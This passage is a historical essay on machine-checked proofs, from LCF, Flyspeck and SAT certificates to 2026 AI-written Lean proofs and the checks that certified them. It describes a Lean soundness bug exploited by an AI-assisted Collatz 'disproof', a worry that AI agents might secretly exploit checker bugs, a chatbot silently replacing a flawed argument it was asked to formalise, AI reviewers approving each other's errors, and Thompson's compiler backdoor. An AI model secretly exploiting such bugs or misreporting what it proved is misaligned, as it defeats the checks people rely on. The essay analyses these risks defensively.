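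LCF could also discard each step once the kernel had carried it out, which solved the memory problem. HOL Light, a later proof assistant of this kind, has a kernel of only a few hundred lines, with ten rules and three axioms. A small kernel can still contain a mistake, as Lean users found in 2026.

The alternative is to store the whole proof as a *proof object*, so that someone else can check it without using the original system. Rocq works this way, as did the earlier proof assistant LEGO. Its developer, Randy Pollack, explained in a mailing-list post, *computer proofs*, that anyone who knew the rules could write a program to recheck LEGO's proofs without knowing how LEGO worked. He claimed only that the checker would be much simpler than many textbook proofs, not that it would provide absolute certainty.

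Proof objects are certificates that protect against mistakes in the original kernel, which LCF's users had to trust, but they can take up a great deal of space. Users of an LCF-style system can get the same protection by recording what its kernel does and replaying it in another system.

### The four-colour theorem in Rocq

Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, completed a machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005, after about five years of work, partly with Benjamin Werner. He started from the 1997 proof, which used 633 configurations. The machine-checked proof was about 60,000 lines of Rocq, then called Coq.

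Gonthier wrote a program inside Rocq to test the configurations, rather than trusting a separate one, and proved that every configuration it accepts is reducible. The kernel then ran the program on all 633. If a mistake had let the program accept a configuration that wasn't reducible, his proof about the program would have failed.

Gonthier also had to replace arguments that people normally make by looking at a drawing. He described maps by how their edges connect, which a machine can handle without a picture, and then proved that the result applied to real maps in the plane. To know what he proved, a reader needs to understand only the final statement and its definitions, not the 633 configurations.

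### Flyspeck

Flyspeck, the project to formally prove the Kepler conjecture, needed more people. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that it took about 20 work-years and produced some 500,000 lines. The team finished in August 2014, and *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams et al., 2015) describes how they did it.

They used HOL Light for most of the proof and Isabelle for the list of possible patterns, which had grown to 18,762 because they had changed some definitions. The slowest part was proving a collection of inequalities, which they had divided into more than 23,000 pieces. HOL Light proved these in about 5,000 processor-hours using interval arithmetic, without relying on the computer's built-in decimal arithmetic. A second run in the Netherlands took about 9,370 hours and gave the same results.

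To rule out the patterns, the team also had to show that 43,078 systems of inequalities had no solution. They left the hard work to ordinary software that nobody had verified. A small example from their account shows why this was safe:

x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15
x + y ≤ 6
x ≥ 5

Suppose the software suggests multiplying the second line by 1.42 and adding it to the first. The terms in y cancel, leaving 2.42x ≤ 11.67, so x is less than 4.83. This contradicts the third line. The multiplier 1.42 is a certificate, because anyone who has it can find the contradiction by simple arithmetic. The software may have made rounding errors in finding the multiplier, but HOL Light did the final arithmetic exactly. It checked all 43,078 systems in about 15 hours.

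The team corrected hundreds of small errors in the mathematics. The most serious was in the hardest part of the original text, and Hales and others published a correction in 2010. The team also found a bug in the original program for listing patterns. The bug had not affected the 1998 result, but it caused an early draft of the new proof to miss two patterns. The referees' 99 percent certainty was about right, since the theorem was true but the proof needed repairs.

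The Flyspeck team redesigned much of the 1998 proof to suit the machine, so their work does not quite show that the original was correct. They also had to copy one statement by hand from Isabelle into HOL Light, and they considered this the step most likely to introduce an error. An auditor can compare the two versions of the statement line by line, which is much less work than refereeing the proof.

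As a further check, they recorded every step of the main part of the proof and replayed the steps in another proof assistant, HOL Zero. That part of the proof therefore no longer depended on a single kernel, but the replay left out the long calculations.

### Certificates from SAT solvers

The Flyspeck team still had to understand the proof, but a SAT solver can find a proof that nobody understands. The solver looks for a way to make each of a set of statements true or false that satisfies every *clause*, a requirement that at least one of several statements has a particular value. If it finds a solution, anyone can check it quickly. If it reports that none exists, its user has the same problem as Lam, because a solver with a bug might have missed one.

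Take these four clauses:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or c
4. not a or not c

A certificate that clauses 1 to 4 have no solution can consist of two steps. The first adds the new clause "a". To verify this step, the checker assumes that a is false. Clause 1 then requires b to be true, but clause 2 requires b to be false, so a must be true. The second step states that the clauses contradict each other. With a true, clause 3 requires c to be true and clause 4 requires c to be false, so the checker accepts the certificate.

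The checker only follows the consequences of each step, so it doesn't have to guess or work out why proving a would be useful. Real solvers learn millions of such clauses, and they can produce a certificate by recording each one as they learn it. The standard format, DRAT, also lets a solver delete clauses it no longer needs, which saves the checker time. In the 2010s the organisers of the annual SAT competition began to require certificates, which gave developers a strong reason to support them.

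The most famous certificate settled a question for which Ronald Graham had offered a $100 prize. The question was whether the positive whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that they cannot. The numbers up to 7,824 can be split this way, but including 7,825 makes it impossible.

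Heule and colleagues gave the solver a true-or-false variable for each number to show which of the two groups it was in. The triple 3, 4, 5 became two clauses, one requiring at least one of the numbers to be in the first group and the other requiring at least one to be in the second. Since it makes no difference which group is called first, they put 2,520 in the first group. They divided the problem into a million smaller ones and solved them on 800 processor cores in about two days.

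In every successful split of the numbers up to 7,824, 5,180 and 5,865 are in one group, and 625 and 7,800 are in the other. Because 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², adding 7,825 to either group would complete a Pythagorean triple. That argument is easy to follow, but the proof that every successful split has this feature is too long for anyone to read. The full certificate took up almost 200 terabytes, and checking it took about 16,000 processor-hours, compared with 35,000 to find it.

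Few people could download 200 terabytes, so Heule and colleagues published 68 gigabytes of instructions from which anyone could regenerate the certificate in about 13,000 processor-hours. The certificate does not show whether they translated the problem into clauses correctly. To check that, a reader could inspect the 19-line program that wrote the clauses.

A DRAT checker is still a program that could have bugs. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* describes one solution, in which researchers regenerated the proof, converted it into a more detailed format that took up 389 terabytes, and checked it with a program they had proved correct. The 2016 work took 2,608 days of processor time. Bright and colleagues noted that researchers later produced a machine-checked proof that also covered the translation into clauses.

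### Ken Thompson's compiler

Even a proof checker that has been proved correct depends on the software that turns its source code into machine code. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why this matters in his 1983 Turing Award lecture, published in 1984 as *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

Thompson described a compiler with two secret additions. When it compiles the program that checks passwords, it inserts a second password known only to the attacker. When it compiles a new version of itself, it inserts both additions again. The attacker can then delete the additions from the compiler's source code. Anyone who reads the source will find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the existing compiler will produce another corrupted compiler. Thompson concluded that people cannot fully trust code they did not write themselves, however closely they examine its source.

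The same trick could make a proof checker accept a false theorem, even if its kernel were only a few hundred lines long and many mathematicians had read it. An ordinary compiler bug is much more likely than an attack, but reading the kernel would not reveal such a bug either.

David A. Wheeler published a partial defence, *diverse double-compiling*, in 2005. Someone who suspects compiler A and has its source code first compiles that source with an unrelated compiler, T. This produces a new version of A, which should behave as the source specifies, although its machine code will differ from the original's because T generated it. They then use the new version to compile A's source again. If A has not been tampered with and always gives the same output for the same input, the result should match the original A bit for bit. If A contains Thompson's additions and T does not, the two will differ.

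Wheeler later tried this on several compilers, including one with a planted attack, which the comparison exposed. T can be a poor compiler, and can even contain an attack of its own, as long as it is not the same attack. But a match shows only that A corresponds to its source code. It cannot reveal a mistake in the source, and a corrupted chip could still interfere with both compilers.

Flyspeck's second kernel gave limited protection against this kind of attack, because HOL Light and HOL Zero are both written in the programming language OCaml. A corrupted OCaml compiler could have affected them both.

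## Proof checkers and the Riemann hypothesis, 2026

In August 2026 a team of AI agents wrote 13 million lines of formal proof in 11 days, about 26 times as many as the Flyspeck team had produced in 20 work-years. The agents, copies of Anthropic's AI model Claude, were working on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995. The agents' task was *autoformalization*, in which AI translates ordinary mathematics into the language of a proof assistant, in this case Lean.

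Autoformalization had improved quickly. Hales recounts that in September 2025, people still had to step in whenever a system built by the company Math Inc. got stuck on the prime number theorem. By March 2026 the company had formalised the 24-dimensional version of Kepler's problem in about 500,000 lines, as many as Flyspeck.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Claude's first attempts to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* credits the later success to Prove2Me, a platform from a research group at Columbia University. The platform keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies, so dozens of agents can choose and prove different statements at the same time.

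Before an agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true as written, and caught several false ones. People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. The finished proof used 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. Reading it nonstop at one line per second would take five months.

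Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem himself. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he reported that he had compiled Anthropic's code and that it checked out. Even with 96 processor cores, this took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that the theorem's proof was right, so he learned almost nothing about Fermat. He was impressed that AI could now formalise thousands of pages of published mathematics.

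Nobody starts out 99.9% sure that a new theorem from an AI system is true, so trust in it depends much more on the proof checker than it would for a theorem people were already that sure of. In July, Lean's checker accepted an incorrect proof.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof, produced with the help of AI. Lean's kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey had written in the programming language Rust.

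The disproof exploited a *soundness bug*, a fault that lets a proof checker accept a proof of a false statement. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement would follow. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the disproof needed two unrelated bugs. The official kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda checked that part but lacked a different check, and the disproof filled the part that the official kernel skipped with something that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Nanoda's bug had been fixed a week before anyone reported the Lean bug, so an up-to-date copy would have caught the disproof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule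 out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

Two checkers with different bugs are a good defence against honest mistakes, because a proof written in good faith would rarely trigger bugs in both. They are a much weaker defence against someone who searches for a proof that does, and a capable AI model makes that search much easier.

A third checker, Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had adapted the relevant part from the kernel. Agreement between the two was therefore no better evidence on this point than agreement between two tables copied from Vlacq. Carneiro was working on a proof that lean4lean is correct, but had not yet reached the part with the bug. De Moura thought trying to finish the proof would have exposed the bug.

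A program could trigger the bug only by sending definitions straight to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that normally prepares them. Some users suggested restricting such programs. De Moura disagreed, because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad definitions itself, wherever they come from.

### Paulson's objection to independent checkers

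Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, drew a different lesson. Lean stores complete proofs so that other programs can check them, but Isabelle, like LCF, does not. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) compared storing the proofs to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, only to find that the spare doesn't work either. He wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

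Paulson recommended smaller kernels. Lean's kernel contains rules for defining data structures such as lists and trees, and the Collatz bug was in this part. Isabelle and HOL Light build these structures outside the kernel from a few basic axioms, so a mistake in building them cannot cause a contradiction. Paulson admitted that Isabelle had also had soundness bugs, though he said there had been few.

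De Moura's report two days later included evidence against Paulson's claim about independent checkers. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had helped Lean's developers search the kernel for more mistakes, using an AI model specialised in cybersecurity. The search led to six repairs, and de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the mistakes. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe three of the six repairs as fixing soundness bugs and a fourth as fixing a possible one. One of the bugs could have fooled even people who followed the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs, unless they also used a checker such as nanoda.

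These examples came from a deliberate search for bugs. As far as the record shows, nanoda had not exposed a false theorem that anyone was relying on, so Paulson may still be right about ordinary use. But the bugs were real, and nanoda did not share them. Paulson's argument for smaller kernels is also sound, because a simpler kernel has fewer places for a bug, and Lean's developers have since begun simplifying theirs. A second checker helps with any bugs that remain.

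### Kernels with proofs of their own

Few soundness bugs had turned up in Lean before 2026. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, attributes the sudden increase that year to AI models that had become very good at finding them. For example, Patrick Hulin found one with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers released a fix three days before Kumar published his disproof (Lean, 2026). Some users also worried that an AI agent asked to write a difficult proof might secretly exploit a bug instead. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked to.

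The developers responded by making it easier to recheck a proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new command that exports a finished proof and runs the official kernel on it in a *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer. A stricter setting adds nanoda, lean4lean and two new kernels, con-leche and con-ron. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted, much as Babbage wanted his engine to jam before printing a wrong digit.

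Claude wrote con-leche under Breitner's close supervision, and also wrote a proof that it is consistent. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, they can all be interpreted together as statements about sets in a way that makes the theorems true. No interpretation can make a contradiction true, so if set theory is consistent, con-leche's method cannot accept a contradiction. This rules out both programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof and a flaw in the logic that con-leche implements.

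Breitner had first asked Claude, on 30 July, for a version of nanoda that would justify each step in set theory as it ran. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow. Proving the checker consistent just once avoids that work, as Gonthier did by proving his four-colour program correct before running it. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads (parts of a program that run at the same time), and it executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

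Con-leche's proof does not cover its compiler or the built-in routines it uses while running, which can contain mistakes. The security firm Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reported a fault in how Lean handled pieces of text. For one unusual request, the compiled code gave a different answer from the definition Lean uses in proofs, and Trail of Bits used the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

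The kernel was not at fault in that case. The short proof relied on Lean trusting an answer from compiled code, and Lean had recorded this as an extra axiom, which anyone who listed the proof's axioms would have seen.

Breitner made con-ron to guard against compiler bugs affecting the checker. He used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used a verification tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation follows the same method. The Rust compiler is unlikely to have the same bug as Lean's, so running both versions gives protection similar to Wheeler's diverse double-compiling. But the two versions share a method and a consistency proof, so a mistaken assumption in that proof would affect both. There is also a small risk that a bug in the official kernel, which checked the consistency proof, let a faulty argument through.

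### Buzzard's four questions

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them accompanied by Lean code. Some people took the code as a guarantee that those papers were right, while others thought the summer's bugs had made Lean checks almost worthless. Buzzard disagreed with both. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), he set out four questions that people should ask about a Lean proof, especially one written by AI:

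1. Does the formal statement match the theorem that people have in mind?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

A person has to validate the formal statement by comparing it with the intended theorem. Mathematicians who know Lean can usually do this quickly, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of new definitions, any of which could be wrong.

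Compiling a small proof is routine, but Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He had put the code in a sandbox, since AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. He told Anthropic that he could not make any claims about the work until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him access to a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory.

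Even code that compiles may prove the wrong thing. A library of millions of lines could give a familiar name a new meaning, or state a famous theorem correctly in one file and prove a weaker one in another. A tool called comparator guards against this. Someone first writes a short *challenge* file with the intended statement and a blank proof. Comparator then checks that the submitted code proves exactly this statement and adds no unexpected axioms. It also has a kernel check the proof, but the Collatz bug worked even against comparator, as Lean (2026) warned at the time.

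Buzzard noted that for many of OpenAI's papers, nobody had yet asked all four questions. Eight days later, Lean's users had reason to ask them at once about a much more famous result.

### Certifying the proof

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how the prime numbers are distributed. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros are complex numbers with real part 1/2.

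Mathlib already had a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody had to write one to suit the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year earlier. The statement covers every complex number at which the zeta function is zero, except for 1, where the function has no ordinary value, and the negative even numbers. People can read it in a minute, but they also have to trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function.

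MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland published a running record of his checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He reported that all 175,187 modules, the separate files that make up the proof and the libraries it uses, had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. His 8,322 compiled Mathlib files also matched the official copies byte for byte, so nobody had altered the library to make the theorem easier to prove.

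The axiom audit found only Lean's three standard axioms. One is the axiom of choice, another makes two statements equal if each implies the other, and the third is a rule for treating equivalent objects as equal. The check was important because the proof used Lean 4.33.1, which had the text-handling fault that Trail of Bits had found. If the proof had relied on that kind of answer from compiled code, the audit would have listed an extra axiom.

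Sutherland checked the statement with a challenge file that imported only Mathlib. Comparator and a separate tool in con-leche both confirmed that the code proved the intended theorem. They also confirmed four more theorems, including the corresponding result for Dirichlet L-functions, which are closely related to the zeta function.

Several kernels then checked the proof itself. Some read the compiled modules, and others read an *export*, a 62-gigabyte file that lists every definition and proof in a basic form. The export contains only data, so malicious code in the original files could not run and interfere with the checker. The table gives the results at 22:05 UTC.

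| Checker | Written by | Checked | Verdict | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Lean's developers | Modules | Accepted | Finished about 18:17 UTC |
| nanoda | Chris Bailey | Export | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version | Claude, supervised by Breitner | Export | Accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Mario Carneiro | Modules | Accepted | Finished about 21:55 UTC |
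| Official kernel, two versions | Lean's developers | Export | None yet | Still running on one thread each |
| con-leche and con-ron, as released with Lean 4.36 | Breitner, using AI | Export | Declined | – |
| lean4lean, as released with Lean 4.36 | Mario Carneiro | – | Could not run | – |

The released versions of con-leche and con-ron could not check the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. The released lean4lean could not read the older version of Lean's core library. None of these programs had found an error. The version of lean4lean that did run at first stopped on five modules because it reached a step limit, and it accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

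On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered yes to all four of Buzzard's questions. By then the official kernel and con-ron had also accepted the export, and dozens of people had compiled the code and produced an identical export file.

### How independent were the checks?

Claude helped find the proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude also wrote con-leche and its consistency proof, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. If Claude had misunderstood Lean's logic, the same mistake could have affected both the proof and one of its checkers.

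This would be more worrying if Claude had simply read the proof and approved it. The official kernel applied the same rules to con-leche's consistency proof as to any other proof. Sutherland published his files and logs so others could repeat his work, and many people ran their own checks.

Even without con-leche and con-ron, the proof had passed the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean. Lean4lean adds less assurance than a fully separate checker would, because it follows the official kernel closely. Nanoda is the most valuable of the three as a second check, because Bailey wrote it separately and in a different language. Older versions of nanoda and the official kernel had both accepted the invalid Collatz disproof because of bugs, but their developers had since fixed those and several others.

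The dozens of matching exports are good evidence against a faulty processor or a corrupted download, but weaker evidence against a software bug, because everyone made the export with the same program. A mistake in that program could have made both nanoda and con-leche give wrong results. But the official kernel and lean4lean had also checked the compiled modules, which did not depend on the export.

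The certification could be wrong about the proof only if several checkers had faults that the same proof happened to trigger or that someone had deliberately exploited. One of those checkers, con-leche, has a proof that its method cannot accept a contradiction. This is much stronger evidence than the referees of Hales's 1998 proof had. The remaining risks include an undiscovered compiler or hardware fault, a mistake in the assumptions behind con-leche's proof, and a contradiction in set theory, which would affect much other mathematics too. People must also have read Mathlib's definitions correctly, since every checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

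The size of AI-written proofs may make it harder to repeat such a thorough check. Rechecking the Riemann proof from Sutherland's files takes about 100 gigabytes of memory. De Moura had warned in October that the current way of using outside kernels would not scale to the largest projects. One Lean proof already had more than 50 million lines, and people were proposing libraries of over a billion lines, roughly 60 times the length of Alpöge's proof.

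## What a machine-checked proof leaves unsettled, 2025 to 2026

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to decide whether the statement says what mathematicians meant. Kevin Buzzard gave a short example on the Xena blog. Someone might try to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean like this:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It still compiles, because Lean lets people state things that nobody can prove.

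Accidentally writing a false formal statement is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove it unless the checker has a bug. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If a formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem accidentally covered only exponents that are multiples of 4, an argument that Fermat found himself would prove it, and the file could still be called "Fermat's Last Theorem".

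### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. The company said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was including Lean versions of "many" of the proofs and would add more, but it gave no total. Other people's counts differ. *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), a French news report by Actu Alt Plus, reported that 162 manuscripts were verified in Lean. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%. Buzzard wrote in a November post that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, and elsewhere in the post he gave the number of results with code as 290.

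Some of these people may have counted manuscripts while others counted problems, since 162 is 22% of the manuscripts but 44% of the problems. OpenAI may also have added code between the counts.

A paper can come with Lean code that does not prove its main theorem. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 results, the code does not even state that theorem. Paper 194, for example, is supposed to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression was that it had published some formalizations before they were finished. Still, a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have thought that its proof of the conjecture had been checked.

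Within a day of releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues counted 14 more that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, but this is weak evidence that the code made errors less likely. More than half of all the manuscripts had no code, so all three would have come from that group about one time in six even if errors were unrelated to Lean. The three also shared a sign error, so they hardly count as separate cases.

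### How much a reader has to check

One of the most important results in the release was that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. (The Riemann hypothesis, proved six weeks later, puts the real part of every nontrivial zero at exactly 1/2.) The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement of the result is nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Leech and colleagues point out that this leaves little room for rigging the statement.

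Other theorems need definitions that Mathlib doesn't have yet. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, relies on more than 10,000 new lines. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to Xena, the file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-written library. About 5,600 of them contain the definitions that matter, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

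He thought the best evidence for those definitions was that Axiom had managed to prove the theorem, which says that every finite simple group is on a certain list. This makes sense up to a point, because if a wrong definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and the proof should have failed. But if a mistake had added something extra to the list, the theorem would still be true and the proof would go through.

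Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured how much a person would have to read to check ten results that OpenAI had published with complete Lean proofs in August 2026. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes, while the statements were in separate files that totalled only 55.6 kilobytes, or about a quarter of one per cent of that. But those files also contained 218 new definitions, some of them for ideas that already had standard meanings. A statement about the difficulty of a cryptography problem, for example, came with its own definition of a computer.

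One of the ten results was a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that certain infinite groups can be recovered from algebras built out of them. Within a day, a critic alleged that the groups in OpenAI's counterexample did not meet one of the conjecture's conditions. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted this, and other people found an apparent mistake in the critique, which seemed to be machine-generated. Some participants asked language models which side was right. Four weeks later, Kallel and El Louadi could not find any specialist who had read the 223-line statement and publicly explained what it meant.

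They took no side on the mathematics, but their account makes the critic's objection look weak. They report that the Lean file defines the disputed condition in the standard way, so Lean had already checked that the groups met it. The objection could be right only if that check had failed. A specialist would still need to read the file's other new definitions.

### The Navier–Stokes translation dispute

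The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced a proof that smooth motion in three dimensions can break down in a finite time, with both a written paper and a Lean formalization. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, but deny that it shows the written proof is correct, because the two proofs are different.

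They demonstrate the problem using a much simpler theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a wrong proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write this argument in Lean. At x = 0 that product is −1, but the original expression is 1. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). An AI system that has to produce code that compiles has an incentive to replace a bad argument with a good one, so successful compilation is no evidence that the original argument was correct.

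Bastounis and colleagues slowly compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes proof with the Lean code by hand and found two mismatches. One is in a bound on a function's derivatives. To control m derivatives of the output, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the input and the Lean code uses m + 5, so the Lean result is weaker.

Despite this mismatch, the paper's stronger bound appears to be right. The function is a sum of waves, each with a frequency k. If the input has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴. Taking m derivatives of the output multiplies them by up to about |k|ᵐ, and the operation in the theorem multiplies them by another factor of |k|. This leaves terms of about 1/|k|³, whose sum over all frequencies is finite in two dimensions. The Lean code uses one more derivative, so its terms are about 1/|k|⁴, and their sum is also finite.

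The other mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure. The paper bounds it using one quantity, while the Lean code uses two and a different argument, and it is hard to say which bound is stronger. The Lean code therefore cannot be used to check that step of the paper. Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the written proof is correct, but they have shown that mathematicians who want to learn from the paper still need to referee it.

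They also argue that no program can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which x + y − n = 0 has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and then remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution, so r is undefined and the remark is meaningless. But Lean's usual function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets r to 1, and Lean accepts the remark.

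To avoid this, a translator has to know whether n exists. This is easy to tell for x + y − n, but the textbook could use a complicated equation with many unknowns. Hilbert's tenth problem asked for a general way to tell whether such equations have solutions. No such method exists, which implies that no program can always decide whether n exists. A program could not do so even with the help of a machine that could tell whether any given program will ever stop.

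This result is correct for the worst case, but it gives little indication of how often translation will fail in practice. Similarly, no program can decide in general whether other programs meet their specifications, yet Klein's team verified the seL4 kernel. People have no general method for deciding whether n exists either, so the result isn't a reason to prefer human translators. A translator can also state the doubtful assumption explicitly, as in "if there is such an n, then…".

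### Who decides what a formal statement means?

Kallel and El Louadi make a more general argument, which they trace to Fetzer's 1988 objection to program verification. Suppose someone wants a machine to check that a formal statement S expresses an informal question Q. A machine can only compare formal things, so someone has to write a formal version of Q, S′. Lean can then prove that S and S′ are equivalent, but someone still has to check that S′ expresses Q, which is the original problem. The regress ends only when a person reads some formal statement and judges that it expresses what mathematicians mean by Q.

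The argument shows that no formal proof can settle the matter. It doesn't quite show that the final judge must be human, since a language model can also read a question in English and compare it with a formal statement. Whether to trust the model's judgement then depends on its track record.

The results of using AI to check translations into formal mathematics are not encouraging so far. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, in about 500,000 lines. Meta mostly relied on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who then checked the translations themselves. One of them, Jack McCarthy, examined a book in which Meta said its system had formalized 56% of the target statements, and could not find one without a fatal error. This looks like another case of correlated error,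 since models that misread a textbook in similar ways will approve each other's mistakes. In its records for its ten results in August, OpenAI also described the review as done by AI agents.

People can make the judgement easier without getting rid of it. They can test a new definition by proving familiar facts from it. Two people can also write the statement separately and use Lean to prove that their versions are equivalent. This would catch most slips, though both people could share a misunderstanding, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did.

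Even careful people miss details in a formal statement. Kallel and El Louadi describe one in the Flyspeck proof of Kepler's conjecture, which N. Scharf pointed out in 2017. The theorem limits the density of a packing in a ball of radius r to π/√18 + c/r, where c is a constant. The intended statement had a single c for all packings, but the one Hales proved allows a different c for each. The difference matters little here, because for any one packing c/r shrinks to zero as the ball grows, so either version implies that no packing is denser than the grocers' pyramid. With a single c, however, the same ball size would also be enough to bring the limit within a given distance of π/√18 for every packing.

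Machine checking may make a badly stated theorem easier to miss. A referee who went through a proof line by line had to understand the objects in it, and might notice that the theorem was misstated. When a kernel checks the lines instead, nobody gets that chance, so someone has to be asked to read the statement separately. That work is unpaid and earns little credit.

### DeMillo and Lipton on machine-written proofs

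A proof may be correct and prove the right statement without anyone understanding it. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) attack OpenAI's October release with the argument about social processes they made with Alan Perlis in 1979. They call the release "industrial pollution" and raise three objections, headed specification, regress and utility.

On specification, they argue that a model may misread a conjecture and then correctly prove the wrong statement. Their historical example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, in which the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces equals 2. A cube fits, with 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, but a picture frame gives 0 and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians took about a century to work out exactly which solids the formula covers.

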